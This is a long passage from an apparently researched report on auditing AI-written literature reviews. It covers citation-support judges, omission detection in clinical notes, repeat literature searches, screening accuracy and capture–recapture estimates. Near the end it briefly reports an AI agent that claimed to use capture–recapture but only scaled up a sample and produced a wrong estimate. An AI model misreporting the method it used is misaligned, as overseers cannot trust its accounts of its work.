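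Leung and colleagues' judges see one source at a time and must answer yes or no. If a sentence is accurate but each of its two cited sources supports only half of it, a strict judge would reject both citations. Splitting the sentence first solves the problem, as long as the auditor passes each half that either source supports.

Splitting does not help with a claim such as "most trials found no benefit [3–11]". No single trial can support it, so the judge has to read all nine and count. Even then, the claim could be wrong if the synthesis omitted other trials.

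Combining sources can also introduce errors. Suppose one study links naps to better recall and another links better recall to fewer falls. A review that cites both for "naps prevent falls" has a source for each step, but neither study tested the conclusion. A judge that looks only for supporting statements could accept the claim.

### Eight judges on 624 citations

Leung and colleagues tested how well judge models perform once the claims have been split up and their sources fetched. They generated a long report on 25 unrelated topics, from calculus to Antarctic penguins, with a source for each claim. They then altered about 60% of the claims in 19 different ways. Some changes were simple, such as a wrong date or number. Others reversed cause and effect, overgeneralized a specific finding or mixed true and false statements. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited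 a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. Software divided the report into 624 claim–citation pairs.

To label the pairs, six models first judged each one independently. A person then reviewed all the verdicts and settled the models' disagreements, including 115 about factual support. Errors that all six models made would have been harder for that person to spot. Two of the six were also among the eight judges the researchers later tested.

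Only 18.4% of the pairs, or about 115, counted as factually supported. The researchers had left about 40% of the claims unaltered, so many of those apparently failed too, which means the benchmark also contains errors the researchers didn't plant.

Leung and colleagues calculate *F1*, their main measure, on supported claims. Precision is the share of the claims a judge passes that are really supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the judge passes. The formula is

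F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of supported claims passed, FP the number of unsupported claims passed and FN the number of supported claims rejected. A perfect judge scores 1.

The second measure, *Cohen's kappa*, adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which the judge and the reference labels agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each one's pass rate. A judge that rejected every pair would be right about 82% of the time on this benchmark, but its kappa would be 0.

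The eight judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, and their kappa from 0.58 to 0.70. The 95% confidence intervals for F1 all overlapped, so Leung and colleagues conclude that the judges are statistically indistinguishable. That may be slightly too strong, because all eight judged the same pairs and a direct comparison of their verdicts might separate the best from the worst. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but price was a poor guide to quality.

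Similar scores concealed very different behavior. The published F1 scores and rejection rates imply roughly the following counts for two of the judges:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged (of 115) | 21 (18%) | 54 (47%) |
| Unsupported claims passed (of 509) | 71 (14%) | 12 (2%) |

GPT-5.4-mini was lenient, passing about 26% of the pairs when 18% should have passed. GPT-OSS-120B was strict and passed about 12%. Their F1 and kappa scores are close, but a person using them would notice the difference. The synthesis described earlier had 200 claims, 30 of them misstated. At these rates, GPT-5.4-mini would raise about 26 correct flags and 31 false ones, and GPT-OSS-120B about 29 correct and 80 false. The stricter judge would find about three more errors, but checking its extra flags would take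 more than four hours at five minutes each.

The modest F1 scores also understate how well the judges found errors, because F1 here measures how well they recognize *good* citations. For recognizing bad citations, the same counts would give F1 scores of about 0.90 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.94 for GPT-OSS-120B. On average, the eight judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as partial truths, and nearly all the negated claims. Their more common error was rejecting citations that did support the claim.

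DEER's results show the same pattern. Two people judged 82 of its unaltered claims supported and 5 unsupported. The automatic checker was 77.0% accurate on those 87 claims, so it got 20 wrong. Since only 5 claims were unsupported, at least 15 of those errors were supported claims that the checker rejected. Its lower accuracy on unaltered claims than on altered ones, mentioned earlier, therefore comes more from false alarms than from missed errors.

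All of Leung and colleagues' results come from a single report full of deliberate errors. The rankings also changed on the hardest cases, which were those the six labelling models had disputed. On these, GPT-5.4-mini's F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.78, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 0.75 to 0.67.

### Why some auditors are lenient and others strict

Studies comparing models with human readers differ on whether the models are too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) asked 15 researchers to assess 80 claims from AI-written scientific reports and found that the AstaBench judge was more lenient than the researchers. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared their three judges with two human annotators and found differences in both directions.

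| | Hwang and colleagues | Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80 from scientific reports | 102 and 101 citing YouTube videos |
| Judges | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Agreement with people | 69% on full support | 80–95%, depending on judge and annotator |
| Direction | Model more lenient in 85% of disagreements | GPT-5.2 stricter than the first annotator; Grok more lenient than both |

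The two sides applied different standards, which explains part of the difference. Hwang and colleagues told the researchers to call a claim fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it. The model judge's instructions were looser in places, allowing neighboring sentences to share citations and accepting some sources based on their titles. The study did not test how much this difference in strictness mattered. By contrast, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute to the model's stricter reading of "overstated".

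*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows a similar effect in legal question answering. Its judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct but accepted only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but less specific than the official answer, and the judge treated the missing detail as an error.

Unclear claims also caused disagreement. In Hwang and colleagues' study, many of the researchers' difficulties involved reports from one system, Elicit, whose claims they found confusing. Without those claims, agreement on full support rose from 69% to 75%. A person who can't tell what a claim means is unlikely to confirm every part of it, whereas a model may assume a plausible meaning and pass the claim.

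Models also differ when given identical instructions and evidence. Sadeghi and colleagues gave several models the same abstracts and asked whether each one supported a claim, contradicted it or contained too little information. GPT-5.4 answered "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, classifying as supported 34% of the claims that the abstract could not settle.

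These tendencies can change from one setting to another. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, which used different instructions and often longer sources, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the strictest judges. It passed 28% of the pairs across the tests of relevance and factual support, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4-mini. Someone who chose Sonnet for its boldness in one setting could get the opposite in another.

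Human judgements also vary. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims both had labelled. Hwang and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of people who had varying knowledge of the subject. Agreement with the judge on whether citations fully supported the claims was 63% for people working near their own field and 53% for specialists assessing answers to questions they had written themselves. The researchers suggest that specialists have more exact expectations of what a claim needs. Experts may therefore find a judge too lenient even when generalists find it reasonable.

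Finally, whether a judge appears too lenient or too strict depends on how many of the claims are unsupported. On Leung and colleagues' benchmark, where most claims were unsupported, GPT-5.4-mini was more lenient than the reference labels in about 77% of their disagreements. With the same error rates on the 200-claim synthesis, where most claims are sound, it would be more lenient in only about 12% of disagreements. Hwang and colleagues' 85% is also a share of disagreements. It corresponds to about 21 of the 80 claims, and calculating a miss rate from it would require knowing how many claims the researchers had rejected.

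Anyone setting up an auditor should therefore measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate separately, on claims like those it will check. The people labelling those claims should follow the same written standard as the model. The standard has to settle cases like the nap claim by stating whether a summary may leave out the group in which a result was found.

A strict model is most useful when a doubtful verdict leads to more reading instead of an immediate flag. In tests by Sadeghi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 used alone on abstracts scored only 74.4, well below GPT-4's 82.2. DeepSciVerify combined the two models and scored 86.7, the best result in those tests. GPT-5.4 read first and, because it was cautious, passed uncertain claims on to a full-text check, with GPT-4 giving the final verdict. This method needs the full text, which Sadeghi and colleagues could not obtain for about one paper in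 five.

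## Why omissions are hard to see in a finished text

An existence check starts from a reference, and a support check starts from a claim. An omission gives the auditor neither. If the nap synthesis leaves out the large negative trial, every sentence in it could still pass both checks.

To find an omission, the auditor must first work out what the text should have contained. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written hospital summaries, divides the task into two judgments: whether a fact in the source is important enough to belong in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. An auditor checking a stated claim can skip the first judgment, because the model that wrote the text has already chosen what to include.

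### Missing lines and inserted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very easy version of the problem in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 models a document (a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes) and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this almost perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 of only 71 out of 100.

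Models were much better at finding added text than deleted text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books into the poems at the same rate, three models scored close to 99.5, compared with between 30 and 74 on deleted lines. In code changes, they scored at least 86 on insertions and no more than 40 on deletions. Some of this difference may arise because a Harry Potter line stands out in a poem.

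Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the *attention* mechanism, which lets a model relate each piece of text to other pieces. A deleted line leaves the model nothing to attend to. When they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which fits that explanation. An auditor can't use this fix, because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for audits of texts with only one or two important omissions. The models date from early 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

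### Why a perfect judge cannot certify completeness

Better models would not remove the whole problem. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor could judge every item correctly and still be unable to certify that nothing is missing.

Suppose 10,000 papers might bear on a question and the synthesis cites 50 of them. The auditor has a perfect judge that can tell whether any paper it names is relevant. Checking all 50 cited papers is sure to find any that are irrelevant. But to catch a relevant paper that the synthesis left out, the auditor has to name that paper first. If it checks 500 of the 9,950 uncited papers and none is relevant, the results would be the same whether the synthesis is complete or a large negative trial is among the 9,450 papers it never checked.

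An auditor can look for wrongly included items by reading the review, but items that were wrongly omitted do not appear in the text. The auditor cannot certify that the review is complete if it can ask about only some of the candidates the review left out and has no independent information about how many candidates belong or how well the review covers them.

An auditor that knows the field may still name the missing trial at the first attempt, so omissions can be found even when nobody can prove that none remain. The argument also doesn't apply if the auditor can feasibly ask about every candidate. An auditor told that 12 trials exist would know that a synthesis covering 11 was incomplete, though not which trial was missing. The argument applies equally to human reviewers, so it can't explain why a model might do worse than a person.

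An audit that only removes errors doesn't make a literature review more complete. Suppose a review cites 50 papers, 40 of them relevant, and 60 relevant papers exist. Precision (the share of cited papers that are relevant) is 80%, and recall (the share of relevant papers that are cited) is 67%. Deleting the ten irrelevant papers raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 67%.

### Planted errors in lists of synonyms

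Chen and colleagues also tested how well models find the two kinds of error. They took 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. A model reviewed three versions of each list: one correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. It could propose both deletions and additions.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Needless additions per correct list |
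|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models caught planted insertions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. The ratio fell to 2.3 for the largest model, but that model also proposed about five times as many needless additions, so much of its gain in catching omissions may have come from guessing more.

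WordNet leaves out some genuine synonyms, so it isn't always clear whether a word counts as missing. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test with clear right answers. They showed GPT-5.1 a list of 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed answer. Finding an omission only required reading through the 15 words. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong inclusions and 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the answers that were already correct. The researchers subtract this false-alarm rate from the detection rate and conclude that they cannot distinguish the model's detection of omissions from its false alarms. That correction is probably too severe, because any needless addition counts as a false alarm, whereas a detection requires naming a particular missing word.

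All these reviewers worked alone, and when checking the synonym lists they had only the proposed answer to work from. The researchers did not try giving them the correct number of items, a checklist of categories or a search tool, any of which might narrow the gap.

Extra reasoning can narrow a related gap. Without it, models were better at judging the 15 words one at a time than at listing all the words that fit the rule. GPT-5.1 scored an F1 of 0.93 on judging and 0.67 on listing. When the researchers let it reason before answering, its listing score rose to 0.98 and the difference almost disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 improved similarly. A model that reasons first can apply the rule to each word in turn. Reasoning helped less with writing tests for computer programs, where there is no simple rule to apply, and the gap shrank for Claude but not for GPT-5.1. The researchers report no planted-error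 results with reasoning turned on.

### Eight judge designs and 500 pairs of clinical notes

A test closer to a literature audit comes from medicine, where doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes. The usual automatic check is a judge model that reads the transcript and the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges detect omissions. The researchers work for a company that sells evaluation tools.

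The researchers first needed notes in which a known fact was certainly absent. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as an answer key, because all 98 that their models audited differed materially from the transcripts. Instead, models extracted the facts from each transcript and repaired the notes to match. Removing a fact was also difficult. About a third of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed verification. The benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and has something added or altered in the other 202.

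The eight judge designs combined three choices: whether the judge checked the note only for faithfulness to the transcript or also for completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or gave eight answers that the researchers combined. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off.

The main measure is *paired discrimination*:

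D = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(tie)

A judge that guesses gets a D of 0.5. One design gave the note with the omission a lower score in 27% of pairs and the same score in 63%. Ties count as half, so D = 0.27 + 0.315, or about 0.585. Across the eight designs, D ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where an auditor has no complete copy of the note to compare. On single notes, the best yes/no design flagged 42% of those with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. The best design that assigned scores flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. Moving the threshold did not help, because the scores for the two groups overlapped almost entirely.

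The failure on single notes depends partly on the model. Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model and again found much better discrimination on added or altered content (0.95–0.96) than on omissions (0.55–0.68). In one of the two designs, though, the model flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and 2% of complete notes. The Gemini model could not run with reasoning fully off, which may have helped it.

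### Remedies that failed

Three changes each raised discrimination slightly: asking the judge about completeness, changing the answer format, and taking eight answers. None let the judge identify notes with omissions at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Rewording the instructions did little more. One judge, which the researchers' company uses in its own product, had a prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered detection from 16% to 13%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%. This was the only wording change that improved detection with no measured drawback, but the false-alarm rate was still above the researchers' 10% limit for practical use.

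They also had a program called GEPA rewrite the prompts, keeping versions that scored better on a set of examples. The most promising rewrite gained 5.2 points of discrimination on the examples used to select it but lost 2.3 points on new consultations.

On a subset of 151 pairs, more reasoning raised a plain judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. Discrimination on added or altered content also rose, so a gap between the two remained.

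### Listing the facts, then checking each one

What helped most was to replace the question "Is anything missing?" with many small questions that have words to test. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides whether each fact is present in the note.
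4. The software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

A second version uses a single call. GEPA had written a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but the prompt did badly with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the judge could follow the instructions and gave most complete notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower.

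| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Names the missing fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best yes/no design | 42.3% | 32.1% | No |
| Best scoring design | 8.3% | 6.5% | No |
| List-then-check pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | Yes |
| List-then-check in one call | 36.9% | 6.2% | No |

The single call finds more and costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But its flag is only a number, so someone has to reread the whole note against the transcript. A flag from the pipeline might point to a drug allergy missing from the note, which a person can confirm in seconds.

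Both methods miss most omissions. If a quarter of all notes contained an omission, a note that passed the pipeline would still have about a 21% chance of containing one, so a pass is very weak evidence that a note is complete.

Giving a plain judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised discrimination from 0.57 to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging the verdicts loses much of this gain. With about 38 facts per note, one missing fact lowers the average by less than three percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of small gaps in complete notes. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of omissions in the 151-pair subset, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%.

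One could object that the pipeline resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, since both start by listing facts from the transcript. Fox and colleagues reply that a simpler list-based method, with its own prompts and its own list of facts, discriminated about as well. A physician also examined ten notes on which the pipeline and the best plain judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time. That physician was one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

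The pipeline is also poor at spotting added or altered content (0.66), because inventing a fact doesn't remove a real one. It therefore can't replace a support check. It also fails when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. Of 57 notes like this, the pipeline flagged none and the single call flagged four.

The error rates were considerably different on real notes. On 261 notes from three commercial products, the pipeline flagged 52% of those with a verified omission and 22% of those in which earlier checks had found none. The single call flagged 85% and 44%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier checks missed. After the researchers reset its threshold, the single call detected 32% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

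Human reviewers may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the other errors, possibly because they know what such a message should contain and so can tell what is missing. That task was different from checking notes, and Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison of their own.

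### Deciding which missing facts matter

A list-then-check auditor has to distinguish important omissions from minor ones. When Fox and colleagues let the pipeline flag missing facts of middling severity as well as critical ones, detection rose to 59%, but the pipeline also flagged 36% of the complete notes. Without guidance, two models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.18). With a written scale, two models reached 0.66.

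Lin and colleagues trained a small model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in the records would be reflected in clinicians' summaries. They used these predictions to measure importance. For a new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 record sentences with the highest predicted importance, and a judge model checks whether the summary covers each one. Those missing from the summary become candidate omissions.

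Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. Both clinicians confirmed only 2.8 and 0.7 for the two systems, respectively, so even experts often disagreed about whether a missing fact mattered. The study measured how many candidates were real omissions, but nobody searched the full records for others. The top 100 sentences contained only about half of those the system was supposed to rank highly, so some important facts probably never reached the coverage check.

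### From one transcript to an open literature

The list-then-check method should carry over best to findings that the synthesis omits from papers it already cites. For reference 14 in the nap example, a model that had not seen the synthesis would list the study's main results, and "no difference between nappers and non-nappers overall" would be near the top. The auditor would then look for that result in the synthesis. Unlike a similarity search, this method does not start from the claim's wording.

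The importance of an omission would be harder to judge in a literature review than in a clinical note. A note should keep most of what matters in a consultation, but a review of 100 papers rightly leaves out most of what each one contains. A careless auditor would report too many trivial omissions. Cost also grows with the number of sources. At 45 cents each, auditing 100 papers would cost $45, and probably more because papers are usually much longer than consultations.

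A literature synthesis can also include a fact in the wrong place, for example by listing the large negative trial in a table but omitting it from the conclusion. An auditor that searched the whole text would find the trial and pass the synthesis. Fox and colleagues propose checking coverage section by section, so an auditor could test the conclusion separately, but they have not tried it.

Studies that the synthesis never cites are a different problem, because there is no transcript to list them from. Published reviews are an imperfect substitute, as clinicians' notes were. A model trained on past reviewers' choices, like OmitEHR, might help rank candidate studies, but it could also learn to overlook what those reviewers tended to overlook. Once the auditor has a list of relevant studies, it is easy to check whether the synthesis cites each one. But making the list requires a new literature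 search, and the audit will omit any study that search misses.

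## Searching again for missed studies

How much a second literature search helps depends on how thorough it is and on whether it misses the same studies as the first.

### Running the second search

The auditor first turns the synthesis's question into rules for what counts as relevant. For the nap synthesis, the rules might admit any study that compares memory in nappers and non-nappers over 60. The auditor then writes its own queries and screens the results, first by title and abstract and then by full text. It opens the synthesis's reference list only after its own list is final, and then compares the two. An auditor that saw the references first might copy their vocabulary in its queries, or settle borderline cases by checking whether the synthesis included them.

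Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, ran a similar comparison. They asked a multi-agent system whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages written by humans, and compared the studies it chose with those in a meta-analysis by experts. The system included five of the experts' seven studies. Its search missed one of the other two, and it could not download the PDF of the other. It also included three studies that the experts did not. One had appeared after the experts' search, another was a preprint on a site the experts had not searched, and the third was included by mistake, because it measured which messages people preferred, not which ones persuaded them.

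The two lists therefore differed by five studies, but the preprint was the only one the experts could have included and didn't. An audit report should give the reason for each difference so that readers don't mistake the auditor's failures for the generator's.

The differences can also affect the conclusion. The experts' pooled effect was 0.020 standard deviations, which is practically zero, while the system's was 0.143, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. A reader would conclude from the experts' estimate that there is no difference, but from the system's that models have a small advantage. Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two results similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance larger than either estimate. Some of the gap may come from how the system extracted its numbers, since it took 20 effect sizes from eight studies and the experts took 11 from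 seven.

*Modular literature review*, which describes a method for reviewing evidence on health policy, reports 29 extra searches run after the main review to check for missed studies. They produced 25 records, of which 15 were ineligible and six were already in the dataset or in the reference lists of eligible articles. The original process had probably missed the remaining four. A screener had wrongly rejected one, another did not mention its control group, and a third left its relevant outcomes out of the abstract. Only the fourth, a record of an ongoing study, was clearly a failure of the search. An auditor should therefore rescreen the records from the first search as well as look for new ones.

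### How much AI search tools find

Dedicated AI search tools have missed many relevant studies. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) tested the research tool Elicit on four published reviews. Elicit found 39.5% of the included studies on average, while the original searches found 94.5%. But about 42% of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with under 8% for the original searches, and it found some included studies that those searches had missed. A tool like this can't replace the main search or show that a synthesis is complete, but it can be useful as a second search that takes little effort.

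In tests from November 2024, *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* showed that several AI platforms combined could find most of the relevant papers with DOIs in its main case study, but they missed reports without DOIs and did worse on a review of observational studies. These tools have probably improved since. Even so, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from October 2026, concludes that models can write good database queries but cannot yet run a search or screen the results reliably enough on their own.

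### Whether people or models miss more

After a search, someone has to decide which of the records it returned are eligible. Studies comparing people with models at this task have produced different results.

The best result for models comes from otto-SR, a workflow that *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested on 32,357 citations from five systematic reviews. It kept 96.7% of the eligible studies, while pairs of graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. Both rejected about 98% of the ineligible studies.

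The developers also used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 reviews from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews in medicine. The original abstract, which Price (2025) reproduces in *Research Article (preprint)*, reports a median of two eligible studies per review that the Cochrane authors had probably missed. The current abstract reports 114 eligible studies, compared with the Cochrane authors' 64, but does not separate missed studies from ones published later. In the updated analyses, the results of two reviews became statistically significant and those of a third stopped being significant. Two people checked every discrepancy. Outsiders have had little chance to test the system because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released it publicly as of 2026.

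People and models did about equally well at screening records for a scoping review of how people interpret each other's gaze. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared the review's lead author, a team of four student assistants and seven model runs on the same 1,131 records. Of the 316 records confirmed as eligible, the lead author kept 82.9% and the team kept 82.3%. GPT-5.4 kept 82.6% and 82.9% in two runs that took about 100 records at a time, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once.

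Seven of the eligible records were each kept by only one of the nine screenings, always a human one. No model run was the only screening to find an eligible record. But models found all six eligible records that both the lead and the team missed. None of these six counts as a unique find, because at least two model runs kept each one.

In the same data, the lead missed 54 eligible records. The student team found 48 of those and GPT-5.4 found 45, so the model would have been nearly as good a check on her work as four trained people. It would have been less useful as a check on itself, because its second run found only 15 of the 55 records that the first had missed.

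Models can also catch studies that two people have overlooked. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements in six software engineering reviews. In a review of time pressure, both human screeners overlooked a study mainly about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models caught it. Across the six reviews, the researchers counted four such oversights, at least one of them borderline, and 45 cases in which a model rejected a study that people had kept.

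*Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at the full-text stage. GPT-5 found one eligible study on ankle replacement that both human reviewers had missed, but it wrongly excluded two eligible studies across three topics. The model read 251 papers for less than $6, so even one extra study could justify the cost, as long as its exclusions don't override the human reviewers' decisions.

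### Why the comparisons disagree

Some eligibility criteria are much easier to apply than others. Figalová and colleagues point out that most tests of models use medical reviews with fairly structured criteria. Their review asked whether a paper treated gaze as carrying social meaning, which is a matter of interpretation. Even the lead and the student team agreed on only 72.8% of the records.

Mäntylä and colleagues traced many disagreements to what particular terms meant. One model classified Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry, while the researcher counted any company that develops software. Both models confused using AI to test software with testing AI. People also tended to keep papers with vague abstracts, whereas the models often rejected them. In one review, a study had to meet only one of two criteria, but a model sometimes rejected studies that didn't meet both. Mäntylä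 and colleagues recommend asking the model about each criterion separately and combining the answers with ordinary software.

The choice of model also affects how many eligible studies are missed. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested three models on the titles and abstracts from five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%.

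The studies also differ in how they decided which records were truly eligible:

| Study | Who decided what was eligible | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR, five reviews | The original reviewers, after reading full texts | Eligible studies that the original reviewers rejected |
| Figalová and colleagues | The review lead, for records that at least one of four screenings had kept | Eligible records that all four rejected |
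| Mäntylä and colleagues | Human screeners, who could change their minds after reading a model's reasons | Eligible studies that people and models all rejected |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | A senior author, but only where there was disagreement | Mistakes on which the model and both people agreed |

In the otto-SR test, the original reviewers would score 100% by definition. The 81.7% is the score of other researchers who repeated their screening, so it does not estimate how much published reviews miss. The Cochrane test is better evidence of that.

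In the gaze study, the lead screened every record and was later the only person to judge the full texts. She made six of the seven unique finds. She could not see the screening decisions while judging, but she probably applied the same understanding of the topic both times, which would favor her own choices.

None of these designs can count eligible studies that every screening rejected, so the recall figures are probably too high. Figalová and colleagues found two possible examples when a later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 records that none of the four original screenings had kept. Judging by the abstracts, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have gone to full-text review. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' design, GPT-5 also chose which papers reached the full-text stage, so any eligible study that it rejected from the abstract could not appear among its errors.

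### Estimating how many studies both searches missed

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many studies neither found. Ecologists call this method *capture–recapture* because they use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) applies it to literature searches.

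Suppose the generator found 40 relevant studies on naps, the auditor found 36, and 30 appear on both lists. The auditor found 30 of the generator's 40, or 75%. If it found 75% of all relevant studies, then its 36 studies are 75% of the total, which must be 48. This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 40 × 36 ÷ 30 = 48

n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of studies each search found, and m is the number both found. Together the two searches found 46 different studies (40 + 36 − 30), so about two are still missing.

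That figure is a rough estimate. One of Webster and Kemp's improved formulas gives 2.75 missing studies, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so five would not be surprising. The simple formula also fails at the extremes. If the searches find no studies in common, it gives an infinite total, and if one search finds every study the other found, it implies that nothing is missing.

The estimate assumes that every study is equally easy to find and that the two searches succeed or fail independently. Searches of the same index break these assumptions. Suppose 60 relevant studies exist, but both searches use an index that holds only 48 of them. The searches could still find 40 and 36 studies, with 30 in common, and the estimate would again be 48. Only two studies would appear to be missing, when 14 actually are.

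Shared wording has a similar effect. Suppose 40 of the 60 studies have "nap" in the title and 20 use terms such as "daytime sleep". If each search has a 90% chance of finding a study in the first group and a 20% chance in the second, each will find about 40 studies, with about 33 in common. The estimate is again about 48. Because both searches find mostly "nap" studies and miss most of the others, their results overlap heavily and they seem to have found almost all the literature.

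The gaze review offers a test on real data, although it concerns screening, where everyone had the same records. The published counts give these estimates:

| Pair of screenings | Found by each | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated missed by both | Confirmed missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and its repeat run | 261, 262 | 247 | 277 | 1 | 40 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 260, 261 | 225 | 302 | 6 | 20 |
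| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 262, 261 | 216 | 317 | 10 | 9 |
| Review lead and student team | 262, 260 | 212 | 321 | 11 | 6 |

The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from two runs of the same model was that only one eligible record was missing, when at least 40 were. The estimates from the two human screenings and from pairing the lead with GPT-5.4 were close to the confirmed total of 316. That total is a minimum, because nobody checked the records that all four original screenings rejected. An auditor should treat a Lincoln–Petersen estimate as a likely minimum, and should not use one when both searches come from the same model with the same instructions.

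With three or more searches, statisticians can fit models that allow for some dependence between searches, but the estimated number of missed studies varies with the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes an analysis of two medical reviews. Two models gave estimates of 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

Another method is to sample the records that the search did not retrieve. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of research that evaluates language models, found its papers by searching titles for keywords. To estimate how many this search missed, the researchers checked a sample from a pool of 132,899 other records on related topics. They estimated that the pool held about 4,761 more relevant papers, so the keyword search had captured about 60% of the total. This method does not require independent searches, but it does not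 estimate how many papers were missed outside the pool. It also needs a large sample when relevant papers are rare, as they were here (under 4% of the pool).

Someone should confirm that the auditor actually ran the calculation for whichever method it reports. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent told to estimate the size of a document collection by capture–recapture. The agent named the method but only scaled up a small sample, which led it to estimate that one source held 100 documents. A proper calculation, based on how many documents had turned up once or twice, gave about 1,498.

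### When the evidence is one-sided

The number of missing studies matters less than whether they would change the conclusion. Suppose an agent researching naps first opens a study that found a benefit, then searches for "how napping improves memory", opens more favorable studies and stops. It may describe every study accurately and still mislead the reader about the literature as a whole.

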